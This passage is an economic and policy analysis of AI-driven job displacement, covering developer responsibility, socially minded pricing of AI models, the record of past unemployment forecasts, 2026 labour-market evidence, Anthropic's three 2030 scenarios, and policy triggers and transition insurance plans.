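### Judging rules or judging outcomes

Klinova and Korinek think people disagree about who should handle job losses because they judge economic change in different ways. Some ask whether the developer followed society's rules. If it did, they see millions of lost jobs as a side effect of fair conduct, and think workers must keep retraining and taxpayers must fund the safety net. Others ask what happened to people. They can regard mass displacement as an ethical failure even if the developer broke no rule, and they expect the AI industry to avoid it or ease the adjustment. Klinova and Korinek favour this second approach, and note that people readily accept disruption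 to livelihoods as inevitable but treat unfair or opaque AI systems as unacceptable.

The division is less clear than it sounds, because Mill defended the rules of competition by their results, and the Kaldor–Hicks test considers only results. A person who judges by outcomes could approve of replacing the 1,000 agents if the agents found work quickly and prices fell. Much of the disagreement is between people who add up gains and losses and people who also consider who bears the losses and how badly off they already are.

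Klinova and Korinek, who do not treat automation as bad in itself, propose seven questions for estimating its full effect on the demand for work. The first is which workers lose their jobs and where, and later ones cover how the effects spread through prices, suppliers, competitors and wages. Suppose software lets each worker produce 10% more. If sales stay the same, a firm with 110 workers needs only 100, so ten people lose their jobs even though the software only assisted them. If the firm cuts its prices and sales rise by more than 10%, it will need to hire. The effect also depends on whether displaced workers can do the new jobs. In the grocery trade, driverless delivery would displace drivers, but many of them could take similar jobs packing the additional orders, whereas customer service agents replaced by chatbots usually can't become AI engineers.

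They also compare displacement with pollution. Even without a carbon tax, they argue, a company has a moral responsibility to reduce its emissions voluntarily. Market prices likewise leave out the harm from unequal incomes, disrupted livelihoods and distressed families, so they think developers should take account of it until regulation does. An economist would object that the lost wages are a pecuniary loss, which other people's gains can offset. That is a good answer for wages, but not for everything on their list. When a town's main employer closes, children's schooling can suffer and some people die from drink or drugs. Unlike lost wages, these harms do not become someone else's gain through cheaper telephone service, so the comparison with pollution is strongest for them.

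Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* turn this approach into a procedure. Organisations should work with affected workers to plan for each risk they identify, starting with the most severe and then the most likely. The impacts to assess include effects on wages and employment. A developer that followed the procedure would not have to pay displaced workers, but it could not use the fact that they work for another employer as a reason to ignore them.

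Klinova and Korinek ask more of developers if AI makes all human labour redundant. Developers would then have to devise ways of sharing the gains that do not depend on paid work. Whether or not they should have that task, the part of the objection about employers would no longer apply, because few workers would have one.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

The economic case for leaving pecuniary losses alone assumes that people can insure themselves against bad luck and borrow to get through it. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when insurance is missing or information is poor, the losses and gains caused by price changes no longer cancel out, and markets are generally inefficient. This may apply to automation.

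Suppose that installing a machine now rather than in two years is worth $60,000 to a firm and its customers, but costs a worker $50,000 in wages while she learns another trade. The change seems efficient, because the winners could compensate her. If she can borrow, she can spread the loss over 20 years at $2,500 a year plus interest, which is manageable. If no bank will lend to her, she must live on $25,000 a year less for two years. She might lose her house, and she would give up $75,000 of later earnings to avoid that drop in income. By that measure, her loss is greater than the others' gain, and waiting two years would have been better. The firm has no reason to wait, because it considers only the wages it will save.

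Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi built a full model of this problem in *Inefficient Automation* (2024). Displaced workers in the model take time to move into other work and can borrow only a limited amount. Firms automate too quickly because they ignore how hard the transition is for workers. A government that cannot remove the borrowing problem should therefore slow automation, even if it has no interest in reducing inequality. Automation is excessive in this model because of workers' limited ability to borrow, rather than because dismissed workers stop buying other firms' products, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

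These models undermine the claim that job losses are only transfers from one group to another. They give less support to the claim that developers must act. The most direct remedy is better unemployment insurance or publicly backed loans, and the next most direct is a tax or rule that slows adoption. These are all measures for governments to take. Developers can still give workers and officials time to prepare, and can avoid lobbying against measures that would help.

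### How a socially minded developer would set prices

A developer sets the price of its models, a tool that no government department controls directly. In *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) worked out how a company should set that price if it cares about society as well as profit. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

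They imagine a single company selling an AI that can replace the workers in one occupation. The company wants three things:

- profit;
- the welfare of households, with more weight on poorer ones;
- stability, meaning that workers' pay should not fall far below what it was before.

A company that wanted only profit would follow a standard formula called Lerner's rule, (P − MC)/P = 1/ε, where P is the price and MC is the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers react to price, so an elasticity of 3 means that a 1% higher price reduces sales by 3%. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that combines the company's motives. M is 1 for a company that seeks only profit, which would charge $15 if the elasticity were 3 and the cost $10. If concern for welfare reduces M to 0.5, the price falls to $12. At an M of zero, the company charges $10 and makes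 no profit on the sale. Concern for stability raises M and can push it above 1.

The two social concerns favor opposite changes in the AI's price because that price also sets the pay of the people who compete with it. In the model, the AI's work is indistinguishable from a person's, so no employer will pay a worker more than the AI costs. A lower price helps everybody who buys the product, and their total gain is larger than the company's lost profit, but it also cuts the wages of workers who remain in the occupation. A company motivated by welfare considers both effects, while one motivated by stability considers only the fall in wages. Lehr and Restrepo suggest that a company might focus on wages because people notice their pay more than prices and get status from it, or because the company wants to avoid public anger.

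They ran the model for 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do each job at half the cost of a worker. In the main scenarios, the company would give up $1 of profit to provide households with $2 of benefit, or to raise the average displaced worker's wages by $2. For a low-paid job at $20 an hour, the AI costs $10 an hour to run, and their results imply roughly these prices.

| What the company cares about | Price at launch | Price in the long run |
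|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Profit and welfare | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| Profit and stability | More than $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Profit, welfare and stability | $13.30 | $12.00 |

Even at the highest of these prices, the worker does not keep her old wage. At $13.20 she has lost about a third of her pay, and at $11.50 more than two-fifths. Concern for stability fades with time because workers leave the occupation, but in the model only 4% leave each year, so about four-fifths of them would still be there after five years.

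Keeping AI expensive to protect low-paid workers is a poorly targeted way to help the poor. Lehr and Restrepo found that these workers often live in households that are not poor. The average American cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings that AI could reduce. Making a company's preference for helping poorer households ten times stronger raised its markup on AI for the lowest-paid jobs by only about one percentage point.

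Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a developer with great market power usually does the most good by not exploiting it, except perhaps at the very beginning. They argue against taxing AI in that situation, since the company already keeps prices high and AI scarce. They calculate that a government planner with the same social concerns would set the price for the low-paid job at about $10.70 at launch and eventually at cost, which is lower than even the socially minded company would go.

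The result depends heavily on there being one dominant seller. When several companies compete, prices are already near cost, so cutting them further brings little benefit, and concern for workers becomes the main reason to depart from the market price. This better describes a market in which developers fear losing customers to one another, although a company in that position has less freedom to charge more. The model also assumes that, apart from ordinary discounting, a dollar is worth as much to a household in a bad year as in a good one, which rules out the hardship that Beraja and Zorzi describe. It further assumes that no one spends time unemployed. Both assumptions make quick, cheap deployment look better than it might be.

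Lehr and Restrepo also added taxes and benefits to the model. The more of a worker's loss the public system covers, the less reason the company has to hold back. With complete redistribution, it could ignore the effect on wages and concentrate on making AI cheap. The objection is therefore most convincing in countries with generous benefits. Where the state replaces little of a lost wage, a developer that cares about workers has more reason to go slowly at first and good reason to support better benefits.

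## How well technologists foresee job losses

A developer can plan for displaced workers only if it can roughly predict how many people will lose their jobs and when. Critics of a duty to plan say that nobody can predict this, and that plans built on bad forecasts waste money or do harm. Technologists have predicted mass unemployment since the first computers, so some of their forecasts are old enough to check.

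### Three forecasts

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he told the head of the American car workers' union that cheap computers connected to sensors and machinery would lead to factories without employees. He wrote that the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous" under existing industrial arrangements. He guessed that the situation would become critical within ten to twenty years, but thought large-scale industrial unemployment might come within two years if a war made it urgent to replace mobilised workers.

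The Korean War began ten months later, and American unemployment fell to about 3%. It rose to nearly 7% in 1961, after a recession, but in 1969 it was 3.5%. Wiener predicted the technology much more accurately. His description of a programmable machine that reads instruments and moves equipment fits the controllers that factories later installed fairly well.

*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a blog post assessing his prediction, argues that he relied too heavily on the argument that employers will dismiss people whose work a machine can do. He overlooked that cheaper goods tend to leave customers with money to spend on things that other people make. Some readers replied that Wiener was early rather than wrong, because he expected machines to replace ordinary mental work, which had not yet happened. One of them could find no timescale in his writings, but the letter gives one,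 which ended in 1969. Their reply may still be right about machines that can do most mental work. The post also notes that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation in the first wave, including 160,000 members of the union he had warned.

In the 1960s John Snyder, president of the machine maker U.S. Industries, said that automation was replacing workers at a rate of 40,000 a week, or about 2.1 million a year. This claim was about the present, so the right statistics could have tested it immediately, but nobody had them. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on a new national commission on automation, said, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it." Robinson (1965) reported in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* that neither Snyder nor the Secretary of Labor, who believed that automation created more jobs than it destroyed, had reliable figures.

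The available figures counted against Snyder's estimate. Economists at the Department of Labor said that 1.5 to 2 million jobs disappeared each year for all reasons, including bankruptcies, outdated factories and changing consumer tastes. Manufacturing lost an average of only 187,000 jobs a year during the 1950s, and 2.5 to 3.5 million new jobs appeared each year across the economy. Snyder's number is close to the total for all causes, so he may have blamed automation for nearly every job that vanished. Other forecasters in the late 1950s expected unemployment to reach 10% in 1965, but it was below 5% when Robinson wrote.

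In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). No such rise had occurred by May 2026, and unemployment was 4.0% that November. For it to reach 10% by May 2030, the end of the forecast period, about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work.

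The word "could" will make the forecast hard to refute even in 2030. People also repeat it in stronger forms. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, applies it to half of all white-collar jobs, which would include senior ones. Amodei's own emphasis has changed too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he was again warning of lasting job losses. Because the versions differ, a fair assessment in 2030 should use the one from May 2025.

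Economists have not done much better. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a prominent study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. The government's forecasts for individual occupations usually got the direction right but had little predictive value beyond extending past trends.

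### Employment in late 2026

The most detailed evidence that people may already be losing jobs to AI concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed the work is to language models, and measured how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

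Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. That left employment in the exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

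The headline figure has changed partly because the method changed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a decline of 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% that November. Both figures adjust for changes affecting whole firms, whereas the 19% figure is a simple comparison. On that simple measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, a rise of four percentage points rather than the six implied by comparing 13% with 19%.

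Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other possible causes, such as tariffs, reliance on immigrant workers and excessive hiring during the pandemic.

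McCrory, the Anthropic economist, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026. He had compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not worsened for the more exposed workers relative to the others. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory also acknowledged that hiring of young people had weakened in highly exposed roles. McCrory forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. That forecast can be judged in July 2027, much sooner than Amodei's forecast.

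Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with recent graduates in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

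Chatbots can do much of the work in call centres. In October 2026 Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that the industry's worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was down from a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which went back to 2009. Yet The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that outsourcing firms in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, were still expanding.

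### Why these findings can all be true

A large loss for a small group barely changes a national total. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce, and employment among them is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, the missing jobs amount to about 0.6% of the workforce. If two-thirds of the people affected find other work, stay at university or stop looking, unemployment rises by only about 0.2 percentage points. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) gives the same explanation for why the losses change total employment only slightly.

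The studies also count different things. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* but is not unemployed in the data that McCrory or Fairlie and Wu used. She may still have been displaced, since displacement includes lost pay. Revelio's figure covers one occupation worldwide, so it can fall while American unemployment stays flat. It can also fall while the Philippines gains jobs, since firms can move calls there from richer countries. The Philippine total also includes back-office and computing work.

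American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell by a tenth of a point. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration can shrink the labour force as easily as AI can, so the figures don't strongly support either Amodei or McCrory.

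By the end of 2026, there was good evidence that mass displacement had not yet happened and suggestive evidence that there were fewer openings for beginners. Neither finding is much help in predicting employment in 2030. Brookings argues that any lasting effect of such recent technology would probably take years to appear in the data.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 instead of making a single forecast. In the model, AI can do only the tasks of knowledge workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up about 62% of employment. Other workers, such as electricians and cooks, are affected indirectly.

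| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automated, not assisted | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. In the substantial scenario, three-quarters of that 12% is automated, so people lose 9% of the economy's tasks. New tasks replace a quarter of the loss, leaving a net loss of 6.75%. The net loss is 1% in the modest scenario and 27% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore has 7.5 times as much AI use as the modest one, but 27 times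 the net loss of tasks.

Overall productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is labour's share of national income, m is the share of tasks AI can affect, d is the share of that work done with AI, and a is the gain per task in logarithms. For the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%, close to the full model's 3.1%. GDP rises by more than productivity because businesses also invest in more equipment.

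Two further inputs set how quickly displaced workers find jobs: how fast employers outside knowledge work advertise new positions, and how well people can search outside their own group of occupations. In normal times, searching outside the group is only 17% as effective as searching inside it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
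|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% in 2026) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
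| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario produces unemployment within Amodei's forecast of 10–20%, and then only near the bottom of that range. Even a technology that raises GDP by 8.3% in a few years leaves unemployment at 4.6%, which is historically ordinary.

However, unemployment depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, total unemployment would reach 15.2% if knowledge workers' pay adjusted very slowly. If it adjusted immediately, unemployment would be 3.1%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss this large drop in wages.

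Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so the 2026 figures, which show little disruption, are consistent with all three.

The model omits the process at the centre of *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which people who lose their income cut their spending and others lose their jobs as a result. It assumes that displaced workers who switch careers immediately earn as much as others in their new occupation, although real career-changers usually earn less. Both choices make displacement look milder. The model also leaves out advanced robots, recessions and financial crises, as well as any government response, which might soften the losses.

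Anthropic asked outside economists to comment on a draft, and its *What will our economic future look like?* lists their unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll thinks such growth would require, among other things, automation to spread much faster than it ever has and people to keep buying more of whatever AI makes cheap.

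### The cost of preparing and of not preparing

Even when forecasts are this uncertain, a government or developer can compare the cost of preparing for a shock that never comes with the cost of being unprepared for one that does. The table below uses the model's unemployment figures and a labour force of 170 million. It assumes that modest preparations, such as better data, modern benefit offices and tested retraining schemes, cost $20 billion in total by 2030. It also assumes that, without them, each additional unemployed person suffers $10,000 of avoidable losses, for example by selling a home because benefits arrive late. Both dollar figures are invented for illustration.

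| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unemployed people | 0.2 million | 1.4 million | 14 million |
| Cost of preparing | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Avoidable losses if unprepared | $2 billion | $14 billion | $140 billion |
| Net result of preparing | $18 billion worse | $6 billion worse | $120 billion better |

Preparing loses money in the modest and substantial scenarios, but it is still worthwhile if the extreme scenario is likely enough. The probability of the extreme scenario must be at least about 13% if the only alternative is the modest scenario, or about 5% if the only alternative is the substantial one. If preparation prevents only half of the avoidable losses, the 13% threshold rises to about 28%. For comparison, the specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment by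 2030 at 11%, although their category was much broader than unemployment.

More expensive measures are harder to justify in advance. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, payments of about 9% of GDP would keep knowledge workers' total income where it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be over 20% better off. The payments would total roughly $4 trillion a year, about the same share of GDP as Social Security and Medicare combined. In the modest scenario, such payments would cost about $3 trillion a year and go mostly to people who had lost nothing. Blocking AI's spread in that scenario would forgo around $540 billion of output in 2030 to keep unemployment a tenth of a point lower.

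A trigger avoids much of this waste, because a legislature can agree on the payments now and make them only if the losses appear. It would need to respond to falling pay as well as unemployment. If the legislature waits to design it until the effects are clear, the technology may by then be too entrenched to change easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. There may also be less money to share than in the extreme scenario. In one variant of the model, AI automates a lot of work but raises GDP by only 7.2%, and compensating knowledge workers would take 84% of that gain.

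Korinek and colleagues call preparation "the prudent course." The calculation supports cheap or conditional measures, but not large permanent programmes based on the extreme scenario alone.

### False alarms

The table leaves out the harm that warnings can do. A student who gives up an accounting degree because of a forecast loses years of higher earnings if the forecast is wrong. Officials who hear several false alarms may ignore a correct one. In 2026 Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, said publicly that he worried the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise that summer, so a student who changed course because of his warning may have done so unnecessarily.

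Some forecasts of job losses might look like false alarms because people heeded them and protected themselves. A companion article to Robinson's quotes a labour relations official who thought that clauses in union contracts had softened automation's effect on car workers. Defending forecasts this way has limits, because the same argument could excuse any failed prediction. It explains little of Snyder's error, which came from having no reliable count.

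Technologists seem to know more about what their products will soon be able to do than about how the economy will respond. Wiener, for example, described the machine well but misjudged the labour market. Moll thinks AI insiders expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy, and compares them with German industry insiders during the gas crisis of 2022. Nolan reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

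The scenario model's results depend heavily on the factors that developers know least about. In the extreme scenario, AI helps with 30% of all work and people lose a net 27% of tasks. With the same technology and rate of adoption, the net loss is 7.5% if AI automates half of that work and every two automated tasks lead to one new task, as in the modest scenario. A developer can test what its next model can do, but it has a much weaker basis for predicting how employers will reorganise their offices, what new work will appear or how quickly a former bookkeeper can become an electrician.

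Developers therefore have a stronger duty to warn about capabilities than to predict unemployment. For example, a developer could tell labour ministries and unions that a model due in six months resolves 70% of billing calls without a person, and state what each call costs. Outsiders could test the claim soon after release, which matters because the developer is also advertising a product. Call-centre managers and labour economists could use the developer's figures to estimate how many agents would lose work. Even if their estimate was wrong, the agents would have had six months' notice.

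## Whether law and institutions can keep up with innovation

Six months' notice helps call-centre agents only if somebody can act on it in that time. Many people doubt that governments can. They argue that technology changes faster than law, so legislators agree on a response only after the workers they meant to help have spent their savings.

People who doubt that law can keep up with innovation argue either that legislators act too late or that, when they do act early, they know too little to act well.

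### Acting too late

Larry Downes, who writes about business and technology law, argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, attributed this "pacing problem" to two causes in a 2011 book. Many laws assume that technology and society will stay much as they are, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating those laws.

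American unemployment insurance is best suited to workers who will soon find a similar job. As Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, it generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. A bookkeeper who needs two years to qualify as a nurse would lose those benefits long before finishing. The tax system also depends on paid work. Wenger (2026) notes in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that taxes on labour bring in two-thirds of federal revenue, so displacement could reduce that revenue just as more people need help.

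The "China shock" shows how much harm delay can do. Chinese imports led to the loss of about 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. According to Dynan and colleagues, much of the policy discussion began only after the damage was deeply entrenched. Employment in the affected places eventually recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered those labour markets. Few of the workers who lost their jobs benefited.

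But Congress had already created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade, in 1962. It later let the programme's authorisation lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim. ChatGPT came out five months after that cut-off. This failure had more to do with political priorities than with the speed of technology.

Congress can also move fast. In March 2020 it passed a large expansion of unemployment benefits two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Paying the right people was harder than passing the law. Congress chose a flat supplement of $600 a week largely because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wage.

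Some laws don't need to keep up with technology. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs whether the cause was AI, a tariff or a bankrupt employer. The economist Martha Gimbel makes a similar case for relying on it in *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument. Keeping up is much harder for rules that have to define a technology, such as a tax on AI companies.

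### Acting too early

"When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," wrote David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people see the need, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. It becomes expensive because people have built so much around the technology. A bank can drop a chatbot in an afternoon while still testing it, but once the bank has closed its call centre, ended the lease and rewritten its procedures, bringing back 1,000 agents would take years.

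Laws passed early can easily help the wrong people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon outperform them. If a government had responded by paying radiologists to retrain, it would have moved them out of an occupation that hospitals were still struggling to fill almost a decade later. The European Commission had a similar problem when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators had to add after ChatGPT appeared.

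*De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, connects this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge that millions of people have about their own work and wants. AEI expects big changes in the demand for labour but thinks there is too little information to say how they will affect specific jobs.

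### What follows for technologists

Someone who accepts both versions could conclude that planning is futile. A developer that drafts a retraining law today is guessing, and if it waits until it knows more, Congress will pass the law too late. On this view, developers should build their products and let people adapt as they always have.

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If governments act late because they learn late, then developers, who learn first, should tell them. An early warning gives a labour ministry more time and makes an early decision less of a guess.

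However, Hayek's argument limits what developers can contribute. They don't know how thousands of employers will reorganise their offices either, as their past forecasts show. The pacing problem therefore gives developers a strong reason to report what they know, but a weaker reason to design the whole response.

Collingridge thought decision-makers should expect to be wrong and choose options they can monitor and correct cheaply, rather than seek better forecasts. By that standard, a small wage insurance scheme that a legislature can enlarge or close is better than a permanent programme built around one forecast.

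### Bringing foresight into research

The political scientist David Guston, of Arizona State University, developed an approach called anticipatory governance, which has three parts. Researchers and others explore several plausible futures without trying to predict one, members of the public discuss what they would want, and social scientists work alongside engineers while the engineers can still change their designs. In March 2008, for example, Guston's centre helped bring together 74 ordinary Americans at six sites to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities, though no agency had to follow their recommendations.

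Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a similar framework, responsible innovation, in a 2013 article. It asks researchers to anticipate consequences, examine their own assumptions, include other people and change course in response. The last requirement is the most demanding, and the article describes a case in which it had some effect. British scientists studying ways to cool the planet wanted to test equipment by spraying water from a balloon through a one-kilometre hose. Their public funders set up an independent panel that had to be satisfied on five points before the test could go ahead. The panel accepted the team's plans for safety and legal compliance but wanted more work on possible uses and public opinion. The funders postponed the test, and in 2012 the team cancelled it, partly because of concerns about a patent application and the lack of rules for such research.

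An AI developer could set up a similar review before releasing a product for call centres. The panel might include agents, employers and labour officials, and it could ask how many calls the product can handle without a human agent, what it will cost and how much notice staff at the companies buying it will get. But the balloon team depended on public money, so its funders could stop the test. A developer that runs its own panel can overrule it, and has a commercial reason to do so if a rival is about to release something similar. The review would still produce information in time for others to use.

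### Deciding on the response in advance

A legislature can also shorten the delay with a trigger. Suppose unemployment starts at 4.5% and rises by half a percentage point a month, while benefits last six months.

| Month | Unemployment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | The first workers lose their jobs and start claiming benefits |
| 4 | 6.5% | A trigger set at 6.5% extends benefits |
| 6 | 7.5% | Without an extension, the first workers' benefits run out |
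| 9 | 9.0% | Legislators who started from nothing pass a law |

The trigger fires two months before anyone runs out of benefits. With the new law, the first workers go three months without income.

A trigger's timing depends on its design. Monthly figures jump around, so designers often use a three-month average. In this example the average reaches 6.5% in month five, and officials would publish it in month six, just in time. If unemployment rose by only a quarter of a point a month, even the monthly figure would not reach 6.5% until month eight, two months too late for the first workers. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed a trigger that instead activates when the three-month average is half a point above its low for the past year. It would activate in month two of the original example, or in month three with the slower rise, but it is also more likely to give a false alarm. Her indicator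 crossed its threshold in mid-2024, and no recession followed.

The existing American programme of extended benefits has a different flaw. States can choose a rule that adds 13 weeks when average unemployment reaches 6.5%, but only if it is also at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. This works for a recession that ends. If AI pushed unemployment to 8% and kept it there, the rate would eventually no longer be higher than in the previous two years, and the extra weeks would end even though jobs were as scarce as before.

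A trigger can also be tied to the wrong measure. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over three decades, while the share of people who have or want a job falls by 4 points. Starting from 4.5%, unemployment would not reach 6.5% until the end of that period, when about ten million fewer people would be working. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, would automatically expand benefits when layoffs spike. That would work better in a sudden shock, but it would miss firms that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

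Dynan and colleagues suggest pairing an unemployment trigger with an income trigger, under which the government would start buying stock for the public if capital's share of national income passed a set level. The income trigger could respond to a large fall in wages even if unemployment stayed low. Of Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030, only the extreme one would set off a trigger that fires when workers' share drops below 55%.

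### Independent plans from 2026

Several economists and think tanks published plans in 2026. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses into four groups because it finds that people often argue about solutions to different problems.

- Brakes slow the automation of jobs without discouraging the use of AI in general. In 2025, for example, Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.
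- Steers influence the choices of employers and workers. New York legislators have introduced bills that would tax companies that replace workers, or withhold subsidies from them.
- Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose work. They include unemployment insurance, and bills in New Jersey for a "right to retraining".
- Shifts change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth, for instance through a shorter working week or a public wealth fund.

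Brookings favours using all four and emphasises buying time. The groups help to show what a proposal leaves out. A public wealth fund, for example, gives a dismissed agent some income but does not help her find another job. The framework does not set priorities within a budget, so a government that can afford only one new programme would need more guidance.

Most of the other plans focus on buffers. The economist Robert Litan describes the design and cost of insurance against AI disruption in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The cost of such a scheme depends mainly on how many people qualify and for how long. For example, a wage insurance scheme might pay $7,500 a year for two years to workers whose pay has fallen by $15,000. If a million workers join each year, two million receive payments at any time, and the scheme costs $15 billion a year, or a little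 under $100 for each employed American.

A government could save money by helping only people whom AI has displaced. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes unemployment insurance specifically for job losses directly related to automation. This would require deciding why each worker lost her job. Dynan and colleagues doubt that this is practical and ask whether it would be fair to workers who lose jobs for other reasons. As a compromise, they suggest covering job losses from large structural changes, identified by evidence such as mass layoffs or shrinking employment in an occupation.

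In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that the scheme would also bring workers into contact with unions. Displaced workers would gain some bargaining power as well as money. The proposal would probably face strong political opposition because of that added bargaining power.

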